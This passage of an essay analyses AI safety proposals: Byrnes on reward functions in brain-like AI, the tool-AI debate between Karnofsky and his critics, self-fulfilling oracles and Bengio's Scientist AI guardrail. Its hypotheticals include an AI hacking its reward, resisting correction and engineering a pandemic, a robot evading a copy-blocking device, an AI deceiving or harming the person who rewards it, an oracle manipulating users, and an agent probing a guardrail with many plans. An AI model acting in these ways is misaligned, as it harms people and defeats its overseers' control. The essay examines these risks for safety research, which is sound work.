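Byrnes's solution is to assign value backwards from the final goal. The judge starts with a rule that a finished colony is good. When the neocortex imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the judge records that the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. It then does the same for the gear, and then for the lubricant.

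Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose a finished colony scores 100 points and an oxygen machine would raise the chance of finishing it from 20% to 70%. The machine is then worth 50 points. If the machine can't run without a gear and has an 80% chance of running with one, the gear is worth 40. If the gear is useless dry and has a 90% chance of turning once oiled, the lubricant is worth 36. The robot now has a reason to look for lubricant, although no engineer wrote a rule about lubricant.

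Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar. As far as he knows, Hawkins has never called the mechanism risky. A capable robot would need something like it, but the engineers would have to get two things right, the judge's rule and the values the robot learns from it.

### When the rule is too crude

Byrnes imagines a machine running a company. Its owner, threatened with a lawsuit by the shareholders, sets the judge to approve only of a higher share price. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions while learning how to hack the stock exchange, set the price to infinity, and stop anyone from correcting it. The scenario ends with an engineered pandemic.

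The story is deliberately lurid, and Byrnes expects readers to object that share price was obviously a foolish choice. He asks what they would choose instead and how they would write it in code. Because the judge doesn't understand the world, any rule people write for it will be a simplified stand-in for what they want.

Members of Numenta's online forum gave Byrnes several answers in the thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. One member, like LeCun, relied on defensive AI and expected machines belonging to the FBI and the Defense Department to stop the rogue one. Byrnes asked him to imagine that he had just joined the FBI as a programmer and had to write the judge for its machine. He asked what code would make the machine follow properly issued orders in both letter and spirit. The member first suggested a reward for each rogue AI caught, then conceded that this had the same kind of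 flaw as share price.

His considered answer, which was better, was that animals have many sources of reward, which sometimes conflict and are hard to fool all at once. The judge of the company machine could likewise count both lawsuits and share price. This would probably block the crudest ways of cheating, but someone would still have to decide how many lawsuits a rise in the share price is worth.

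### When the robot's values drift

Even a good rule might not be enough, because the robot acts on its stored values, which can differ from the scores the rule would give. Suppose the judge has given the oxygen machine 50 points, but running it would drain the batteries that keep the rest of the colony alive. The judge would give a dead colony a terrible score, but until it encounters one, "oxygen machine" keeps its 50 points and the robot keeps building.

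Byrnes's favourite example is Hawkins himself, who describes in *A Thousand Brains* how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and favours doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to defeat his own built-in motives and still not see what might go wrong when engineers give similar motives to a machine.

The example also raises a difficulty for the idea of the neocortex as a map. If the neocortex has no wishes of its own, it is hard to see how it could oppose the old brain's. Byrnes's explanation is that the thought of eating sweets is appealing, while the thought of being someone who eats sweets may not be, because people also have instincts about how they appear to others. Both feelings start in the old brain, but the second has become attached to a complicated idea that only the neocortex can represent. When the second feeling wins, the person experiences it as reason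 overruling appetite.

We may well approve when a person does this. But in a robot, the engineers' rule takes the place of the old brain, and the engineers would not want the robot to overrule it. Hawkins could answer that a robot with a single simple rule would have fewer competing motives than a person. But single simple rules are the easiest to exploit, as the company machine shows, and adding more rules brings the conflicts back.

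Another proposal on the forum was to let the robot's owner reward and punish it. Byrnes considered a remote control with a button for "good," and pointed out that the robot could learn to value several different things. It could behave identically in training whichever it learned. If it valued the owner's approval, it might deceive the owner whenever it could get away with it. If it valued the owner's pressing of the button, it might force the owner to press it. If it valued only the button being pressed, it could kill the owner and press the button itself.

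He thought the button was promising only if engineers could see inside the machine well enough to tell which lesson it had learned. Hawkins's approach might have an advantage here. Clay says in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* that it is easy to see how Monty reaches its conclusions, which developers mostly can't say of language models. But she is describing the current Monty, which recognizes objects such as cups and bowls, and nobody knows whether a version that understood people would be as easy to interpret.

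### Brakes that the car might want to remove

Byrnes supports safety features, but he doubts that they would work like automatic brakes. His example is a device to stop a robot from copying itself. If the device is intelligent enough to recognize every way the robot could do this, it needs motives, and engineers have to get those right. If it is a simple program that blocks attempts to copy the robot's code, a robot with a reason to copy itself will look for a way around it, and the robot is much more intelligent than the program.

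He would install the device anyway, because it could prevent accidents while the robot is still learning. After that, he sees two options. Engineers could give the robot motives that make it value the device, and perhaps even repair it when it broke. Or they could try to make the restraints unbreakable. Byrnes enjoys a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues for several layers of airtight boxes, metal cages that block radio signals, and laser tripwires. This might work, but a robot confined that way couldn't build anything on Mars.

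He has a similar answer to Hawkins's question about why anyone would design a machine to ignore later requests. Nobody would need to, since Russell's coffee robot already has a reason to resist a change of orders. Hawkins's assumption that machines would accept new requests has another problem. When Hawkins raised the subject at a Numenta meeting, a colleague objected that a machine that obeyed any random human would be very dangerous. A safe machine therefore has to refuse some requests, and engineers have to specify which ones.

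Hawkins probably overstates the resources a machine would need to become unstoppable. A machine that had copied itself to enough computers might be very hard to stop even if it controlled no factories or railways. The Hugging Face hack showed that AI can break into computers that aren't its own. But this is far from defeating every human effort to stop it, so Hawkins is right that the step from misbehaving to becoming unstoppable needs an argument.

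Byrnes objects that Hawkins treats an unsolved problem as if it were solved, though he doesn't claim that any of this is bound to go wrong. He compares the motives of intelligent machines to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi worked out before he built the first reactor. Byrnes has since updated his series on brain-like AI, and a summary of the *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* gives the same central thesis, that such systems will have explicit reward functions and that safety depends critically on their design.

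### What is left of the map

Hawkins's claim about the map itself holds up fairly well. Byrnes agrees that nothing in a learning algorithm that starts from scratch would make it treat making friends as good and being attacked by lions as bad, rather than the reverse. If engineers built only the part that learns, it might well have no motives, and Hawkins is right that it wouldn't develop a desire for power just because it was intelligent.

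One member of the Numenta forum described the kind of machine Hawkins may have in mind, a slice of artificial neocortex that predicts whether it will rain next month, while a person asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Another member replied that even answering a question takes some kind of drive, because the system must choose one output over another. That seems too strong, since a calculator also displays one number rather than another, and it has no drive. Byrnes worries instead that a system without rewards might not be capable enough to solve hard problems.

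Hawkins's argument is also about a kind of AI that barely exists. Monty was still mostly recognizing objects in 2025, while the agents that now carry out long tasks by themselves run on language models. Hawkins and Byrnes both expected language models to fall short of general intelligence. These models have no separate old brain for engineers to leave out, and they learn from the writing of people who had both an old brain and a neocortex.

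Hawkins made a stronger point when he complained that his opponents overstate their case. At the Numenta meeting, he said Russell had claimed that a machine with an objective will always work out how to prevent you from stopping it. Byrnes couldn't remember Russell's exact words, but he agreed that this version was "definitely too strong." Some objectives, such as doing whatever the person in charge wants, would plausibly lead a machine to let people switch it off. To take control of its off switch unexpectedly, a machine would also need to plan ahead, be aware of itself and its surroundings, and reason across many subjects. Engineers could try to prevent the problem by leaving out any one of these abilities, but a robot that has to build a habitat on Mars without help from Earth would probably need them all.

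## AI that advises and does not act: Karnofsky's tool AI and its critics

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AI in general should provide information and leave the decisions to people, as in the forum member's example of a slice of neocortex that forecasts next month's rain. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that wanted to design a safe superintelligent agent, or "Friendly AI." *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his complaints, that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine. Like Hawkins, he claimed that a very intelligent system needs no goals of its own, but he argued from ordinary software instead of the brain.

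His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two-step programs that share their first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. For a route planner, D might be the map and traffic data, P negative travel time, and A taking the motorway. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to install. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores.

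### Why a tool would have no reason to lie

Karnofsky's safety argument is that nothing in the tool's instructions gives it a reason to deceive people. The first step finds the action with the highest P and the second describes it, but neither requires the program to make P high in the real world. If the driver ignores the recommended route and takes the coast road, the planner has still done everything its code requires. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

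Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the "oracles" the institute had discussed, which are systems confined to answering questions. He understood an oracle to be either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. His tool had no wants, so he saw no need to confine it or design its motives.

Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool would treat its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to look things up. If it needed more data, it could display a proposal for collecting it, and people could relax their supervision one area at a time as the proposals proved sound. Others expected advanced AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves and become agents along the way. Karnofsky replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds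 and yield a better tool.

### The parts the sketch left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later in 2012 that the tool sounds simple only when described in English. He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program works out what the user wants, goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch left out how the program would understand the user, model the world, search for plans and explain the one it chose. An agent would need most of the same machinery, so he thought building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

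The search can't go through all possible actions. A plan with ten steps and a hundred options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Practical planners take shortcuts, so their answers depend on the shortcuts as well as on the score. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. They did it by inventing new algorithms. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs, which a route planner doesn't do.

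Explaining the answer is hard too. The full explanation for a single pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Karnofsky replied that programmers solve this problem all the time. The raw calculations of Google Maps would mean nothing to him, but the map on the screen shows him what the program predicts. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret. Today's language models are more like the Netflix entry than Google Maps in this respect.

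The two men also disagreed about what programmers would build by default. Karnofsky thought they would build tools, because practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software that asks for their approval and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control in a skid, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without anyone's approval. These examples are good evidence that software doesn't usually run as a tool. They don't show that it can't, though a stability system that only gave advice would be useless. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that companies would have reason to build agents, and they have since built many.

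### Searches that find what nobody foresaw

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the tool AI proposal in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A 2020 blog summary of the book describes the hope as software that "simply does what it is programmed to do." According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, Bostrom objects that a tool's powerful internal search could discover dangerous solutions or start behaving like an agent without anyone planning it.

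When programmers write out every step, knowing "what it is programmed to do" lets them roughly predict what will happen. In a search, they write only a test for solutions, and the program has done what it was programmed to do whenever it finds something that passes. Suppose a hospital asks for the plan that leaves the fewest patients waiting more than thirty days. The search might propose turning new patients away, and a manager would see the problem and reject the plan. A more powerful search might find a change to the appointment rules that makes the sickest patients give up on getting an appointment, and the manager might not notice that effect.

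Bostrom's worry about agent-like behaviour concerns the first of Karnofsky's two steps. A hard search has to choose which ideas to pursue, and it might benefit from more memory or data. So the program does some choosing and acting before it displays or executes anything. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it ignored existing software. He had a point, since a chess engine constantly selects which moves to examine and has never acted on anything beyond the board. His rule about fixed data would also help, provided the search couldn't get around it. But his examples were as narrow as Boudry's chess program, and Bostrom was writing about a search that could consider almost anything, including the computer it runs on.

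### What a summary leaves out

Suppose people ask for a plan to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would work, and so would curing every disease. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would list both and let people pick the second. Stuart Armstrong begins *Tools versus agents* with this argument for the tool, then asks what the list would look like.

The murderous plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a string of commands, with nothing to identify it as murderous. People would have to rely on the tool's summary to learn the plan's purpose, so somebody would have to specify what makes a summary good. Armstrong argues that this specification takes the place of the agent's goal and that a bad specification is as dangerous as a bad goal. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good,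 "cure all humans" might count as a good summary of a plan to lobotomize everyone.

People can't easily fix this by comparing summaries, because they don't know what is being summarised. Armstrong suggests they could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but he doubts success there would carry over to plans affecting the whole future of humanity.

An accurate summary can also omit the harm that matters. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system without the information that people value music has no basis for mentioning the loss. It can't list every effect either, because the list would never end. To choose which effects to report, it needs a good deal of information about what people care about, but Karnofsky had hoped a tool would let engineers avoid building in a theory of human values.

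Armstrong also fears that a tool will favour plans because they are seductive. Whether it does depends on what it scores. It could score each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or each message by what would happen after people read it. Suppose a horrifying plan would score 100 if carried out, but people would accept it only 1% of the time after a plain description and 80% after a misleading one. A decent plan would score 60, and people would accept it 90% of the time.

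A tool that scores plans ranks the horrifying plan first, but if the plan is described plainly, people recoil and choose the decent one. A tool that scores messages gives 1 point to the plain description of the horrifying plan, 54 to the description of the decent plan and 80 to the misleading description of the horrifying plan, so it shows people the misleading description.

This objection doesn't apply to the tool as Karnofsky defined it, because the tool's first step scores plans. But engineers could easily and accidentally build a tool that it does apply to, just by training a system on whether users took its advice and liked the results.

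### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle that never proposes a plan can still affect events through its predictions. Suppose an oracle must publish one of two forecasts about a bank. If it announces that the bank will collapse, customers withdraw their money and the bank collapses with probability 0.9. If it announces that new investors will back the bank, the news attracts investors and the forecast comes true with probability 0.6. Neither event happens without an announcement. The oracle scores 1 point if its forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong.

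Announcing the collapse has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and announcing the investment has an expected score of 0.6. An oracle that maximizes its expected score therefore announces the collapse. The customers' losses don't affect either score, however large they are. The oracle hasn't lied, since the collapse was likely once it had been announced.

The oracle scores higher on predictable events, whether they are good or bad. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same oracle would predict the investment, and the bank's customers would be safe only because the better outcome happened to be easier to predict.

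Yudkowsky borrowed a grimmer case from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that he will certainly die soon. In despair, he kills himself, which makes the report true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Participants in the 2012 debate disagreed about how likely such behaviour is. Some thought engineers would have to build it in deliberately, because a typical predictor doesn't compare its possible answers by the effects of giving them. Others replied that a general predictor could learn about its own influence as it learns any other fact about the world. For the behaviour to occur, something would also have to favour answers that exploit that influence, as the bank oracle's score does.

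One remedy is to have the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Engineers could seal some answers at random, wait for the event, and score the oracle only on the sealed ones. The oracle then couldn't raise its score by predicting a bank's collapse and so starting a run, because nobody would have read the forecasts being scored. But a forecast made this way may be wrong once people do read it. If the oracle predicts a clear road, drivers may rush to it and cause a jam. Bengio has a similar aim in his plan to train a predictor without letting the effects of its deployed answers influence the training.

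Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, restate the problem for current systems. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one is Shane Legg, who Karnofsky said in 2012 seemed to picture something like his tool. They accept that a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being an agent, but argue that an oracle is an agent whose actions are text if it interacts with a persistent world, where the effects of one answer remain when the next question arrives.

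This is a broad use of the word "agent," since it would also cover a thermometer, which influences the people who read it. The word fits better when a system chooses its text based on the effects the text will have, as the bank oracle does.

Genewein and colleagues add that an oracle trying only to minimize its future errors has an incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. If it is right 95% of the time about tomorrow's weather and 60% of the time about elections, it can raise its average by steering conversations towards the weather. Scoring each answer separately would remove this incentive, but it wouldn't help the bank's customers, because in that case a single answer makes itself true.

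### What the human check is worth

Separating calculation from execution makes some disasters much less likely. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry out this plan itself, but people who received it from a tool would refuse, or, if its wording had fooled them, grow suspicious after the first two deaths. A mistaken answer also does little harm until somebody acts on it, unless reading it is itself harmful. Engineers who see terrible plans can correct the question and run the tool again.

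The check works best when people can try the advice on a small scale. Yudkowsky worried that a tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and that nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but nobody can test a plan for reorganizing the world economy that way.

A check also works only if the person doing it understands what they are approving. One reader of Karnofsky's objection illustrated this with a joke in which a tool displays "press Enter for achieving peace," somebody presses it, and two years later only the crickets are left alive.

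An AI that acts can also have a human check. Bostrom calls a system that carries out commands a "genie." According to the summary of *Superintelligence*, a genie could show its user the predicted results of a command and wait for confirmation before starting. If the user reviews those predictions carefully, a genie might be safer than a tool whose user approves everything.

Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent left to itself, and Yudkowsky conceded that there might be some difference. Armstrong seems to underestimate the safety of advice that people can test and reverse, such as a route or a protein. His conclusion is more plausible for a plan that people can neither understand nor try out in part, because their approval then guarantees nothing about what the search found or what the summary left out.

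## A predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes: Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky thought a tool would have no wants because nobody had written any into its instructions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, doesn't think that is enough for a system that learns. He believes current training methods give AI goals that nobody wrote, and that more capable systems with such goals could cause a catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that even a 1% chance of a terrible outcome is unacceptable to him. His proposal, Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to build AI without goals.

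Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called "Scientist AI." They think the field has modeled AI on people, in whom intelligence comes with an urge to change the world. A Scientist AI would only try to explain what it observes. One part, a world model, would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build smarter AI safely. It could also check the actions of AI agents and block the harmful ones.

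The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues supplied the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of them work at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system.

### Marking what people said

People write for a purpose, such as persuading, selling or misleading. A model trained to continue their text learns to write as they do, and Bengio thinks it also picks up their drives. His team would therefore change the text before training on it, a step they call "contextualization."

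A record becomes a factual observation if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved statement. Otherwise it becomes a "communication act," a statement only that somebody made a claim, with the source, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but it is true that the society made it in 2025, and that is what the system would learn.

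Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to repeat the claims, while a model trained on marked text would learn more about the people making them.

The system still has to work out what is true, which it does by looking for explanations. When a record says someone claimed x, training makes the system consider "x is true" as one possible explanation for the claim, alongside others such as "the author was paid to say it."

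Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. A salesman who would praise it either way says it works. His claim isn't evidence about the drug, so the probability stays at 50%. Then an independent laboratory makes the same claim, which it does for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't. The probability rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Users would then ask about the drug in the factual form and get the probability that it works, rather than a guess at what a person would say about it.

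Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor factual explanations because they are simpler. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what textbooks, chemists and instruments all report, while without that fact each report needs a separate explanation. They call this an assumption that needs testing. It seems safer in chemistry than in subjects where thousands of people repeat the same mistake for the same reason. They do not guarantee that the system would converge on the truth about moral claims.

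### One right answer to aim at

The central component is a predictor, written Q(y | x), which gives the probability that statement y is true if statement x is. Its target is the "Bayesian posterior," the probability that results from starting with some initial beliefs and updating them correctly on all the evidence. If P₀ stands for the initial beliefs, which favour simple explanations, and Dₙ for a dataset of n marked records, the target is

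Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training objective, J, is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. So each question has one right answer, which depends on the initial beliefs and the records, not on anyone's preferences. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for interesting questions, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the "Explainer," helps with hard questions by suggesting intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof, and Q estimates how likely each is to be true.

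The team calls such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and not on their effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is thin. In the interview, Bengio compared it to a good climate model, whose answers don't depend on whether they make us do something stupid.

### Training that ignores consequences

A network could pick up goals during training even if its training target is honest. Bengio's main protection against this is consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or hoped-for effects of its answers.

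The predictor can still forecast consequences. If it predicts a 2% chance that a new bridge will collapse when the evidence supports 10%, training corrects it. But training never rewards an answer for leading somebody to close the bridge.

A predictor rewarded for its future accuracy has a stake in outcomes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier thinkers had assumed engineers would train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions after its release. He sees a huge flaw in this, because the oracle could then gain by making the world easier to predict, and a world where everyone was dead would be very easy to predict. A Scientist AI would instead be trained only to explain records that already exist.

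The rule restricts developers as well as algorithms. Few companies ignore customers' reactions when choosing which version of a product to keep. If a company released two versions of the predictor and kept the one whose advice pleased customers, it would be selecting a predictor by the effects of its answers, which the rule forbids. The company could add what it observed to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

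The paper also states the idea as a symmetry, and a simplified version of its example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker sits on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor publishes the chance that the next step will be to the right, and any figure it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 10 could publish 75% when the marker was below 10 and 25% when it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would still end up hovering around 10.

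In this world, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with no preference should give a step to the right from 5 the same chance as a step to the left from −5. The steering predictor fails this test because it gives the first a 75% chance and the second a 25% chance. A predictor that pulled the marker towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues point out this exception, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are and whether the system's language can express them, which they haven't analysed. The honest target passes the test. They require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike, not that every half-trained predictor pass, since early errors will be lopsided. They admit that this requirement is hard to check from outside. It is also unclear how much the test would catch in ordinary life,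 where a bank's collapse and its rescue are not mirror images.

### A guardrail, and goals in plain sight

The predictor only produces probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the "scaffold," takes the user's question, calls the predictor, runs any searches or tools and selects what to release. If the system needs to pursue a goal, that goal goes into the scaffold, where people can read it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want the predictor to be highly intelligent but to have as few goals and as little means to act as possible.

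Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm H in two cases, one where it releases the answer and one where it gives none. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the scaffold withholds it.

Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system doesn't answer and 1 in 100 if it does. Answering raises the log-odds of harm from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. With α set at 1, the system withholds the answer. If answering raised the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, the increase would be about 0.095 and the system would give the answer.

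But small increases can add up. If fifty answers each added 0.095 to the log-odds, the chance of harm would climb from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 10, even though each one had passed the guardrail. The paper therefore has to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable over a whole deployment if the predictor were perfectly honest. The team says somebody would have to check that assumption for each use. The comparison also assumes that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be if the user is asking how to treat a poisoned child.

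People have to say what counts as harm, but they can do it in ordinary language. Bengio said in the interview that turning "harm" into a formula was essentially impossible, and that he doesn't need one. If a description of harm has several plausible readings, an honest predictor should consider them all, which would usually make the guardrail more cautious. When an audience member at a 2025 talk asked how the predictor would fit into a larger system, part of which would have to know something about human values, Bengio answered that society should decide what counts as right and wrong, democratically if possible.

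### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the predictor systematically underestimated harm. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces such a predictor.

The team calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. Let A be the set of dangerous predictors, and let νₜ(A) be the probability that training has produced one of them by step t.

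Now sort all possible predictors into bands by their score on J, so that those in a band are about equally far from the honest target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks, before training has done anything. C is the most by which training multiplies that fraction within any band. The theorem says that

νₜ(A) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C, so afterward it is at most C × R. The average over the bands is therefore also at most C × R.

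If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the theorem would guarantee only that the chance is at most 1, which is true of any probability. The strength of the guarantee depends on both numbers, and the team acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly.

We can expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous. It could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they shared some feature that it does reward. The team suggests testing for this by checking whether anything visible during training, such as the size of the corrections, predicts which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous.

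Readers who doubt the claim about C can rely instead on a simpler result in an appendix. If the predictor gets close enough to the honest target, and the guardrail would be adequate with that target, then the whole system ends up acceptably safe. But this result covers only the end of training, which no real training run reaches, while the theorem is meant to cover every step before it.

### Fifty wrong answers in the same direction

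The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require coordinated errors. For example, to help an AI escape human control, a predictor would have to rate many dangerous steps as safe over a long period, while staying accurate about nearly everything else.

Suppose the harm requires 50 answers that are each wrong in one particular direction, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of being wrong in that way. The chance that all 50 are wrong is 10⁻⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If the chance of each miss is 0.01, the chance of missing them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same point with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, the chance of playing 100 good moves at random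 is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

That figure is so small mainly because it assumes the errors are independent. Suppose the 50 answers fall into five groups of ten, and the answers in a group are always right or wrong together. The chance of 50 errors is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all 50 answers depend on a single belief, it is 1 in 10. Even a rare shared cause of error makes the chance far higher than the original figure. If one predictor in 1,000 has a flaw that makes each answer wrong with probability 0.99, the chance of 50 errors is at least 0.001 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6 in 10,000.

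Shared errors are quite likely in a neural network, because the same weights produce all of its answers. A predictor that overestimated how quickly people notice manipulation might misjudge all of the chatbot's dangerous turns for the same reason.

The authors know this. They call their chatbot figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, since R is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, however their errors arise. They also require training to give questions about harm at least a set share of the weight, so that a general blindness to harm would cost the predictor points on J. An appendix replaces the simple multiplication with a bound that, within a band, has the form

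exp(K + K′ + log N − dΨ).

The last term, dΨ, measures how rare dangerous predictors are. It can be huge because d is roughly the number of questions the system can answer. The other terms offset it. K accounts for accidental help from training, K′ accounts for any bias in the random starting point, and N is the number of different error patterns that would lead to the harm. If dΨ is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the bound is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, effectively zero. But according to the paper, dΨ can shrink sharply if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary easily without losing accuracy. A single mistaken belief that affects many answers could be such an error.

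Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small enough by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors. Finding none would hardly confirm it, because they might have looked in the wrong place. Sampling random networks won't help much, because the well-trained bands are the ones that matter, and a random network almost never scores as well as a trained one.

So the theorem doesn't establish that a Scientist AI would be safe. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, though, it replaces the vague hope that a predictor won't become a schemer with two claims that people can argue about separately.

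### What the proof doesn't cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee." The proof covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

The Scientist AI proposal doesn't cover misuse. A criminal could use an honest predictor to do harm, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss of control.

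The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by what Pₙ predicts rather than by what would really happen. If the records contain too little about a new toxin, Pₙ might rate a recipe for it as harmless. A predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly would give the same rating, and the guardrail would release the recipe, but the theorem wouldn't count that predictor as dangerous.

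The method for marking the text is also unfinished. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested using existing language models, with some human oversight, to label who said what and draw up a first list of verified facts. Bengio said this was exactly the plan for an early prototype. Mistakes by those models would then enter the data, and a false statement marked as a fact would do more damage than one marked as somebody's claim.

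At Bengio's talk, another audience member worried that attackers would plant false material. Bengio replied that internet text would count only as claims, and that the factual label would be reserved for things people are sure of. This helps against an attacker who writes false articles, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that it doesn't rule out an attack on the marking program.

Finally, the proof stops at the predictor. An agent built on top of it would need a safety case of its own.

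### Objections and replies

Wiblin raised an old criticism of the plan: such a predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each action was to achieve some goal, then carry out the one with the highest probability. Bengio agreed, and he now intends to do this himself. His agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said his earlier presentations had put too much emphasis on the absence of agency, given that companies are asking for agents.

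An agent searching for good actions may also find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail makes this mistake on one harmful plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly block an agent that submits a single harmful plan, but an agent that can try 20,000 different ones has about an 86% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent.

Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand a determined opponent of this kind, and has called the fully adversarial case "hopeless." He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, and that the guardrail reject any action whose safety is uncertain. His team would also train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weaknesses.

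The second remedy isn't available for the system's first intended job, watching over agents trained by other companies, because LawZero wouldn't control both the guardrail and the agents. It would have to rely on the guardrail to detect its own uncertainty. A guardrail could still stop many harmful actions, particularly by agents that aren't trying to get around it.

A more technical objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge," the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk. He doesn't claim to have solved it. He argues that, given enough data and computing power, people could trust the predictor's high-confidence answers, though its answers might omit some of what it has learned. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meaning of the system's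 hidden statements could drift from ordinary English. He has arguments against this happening but couldn't completely rule it out, and he proposed tests to detect it.

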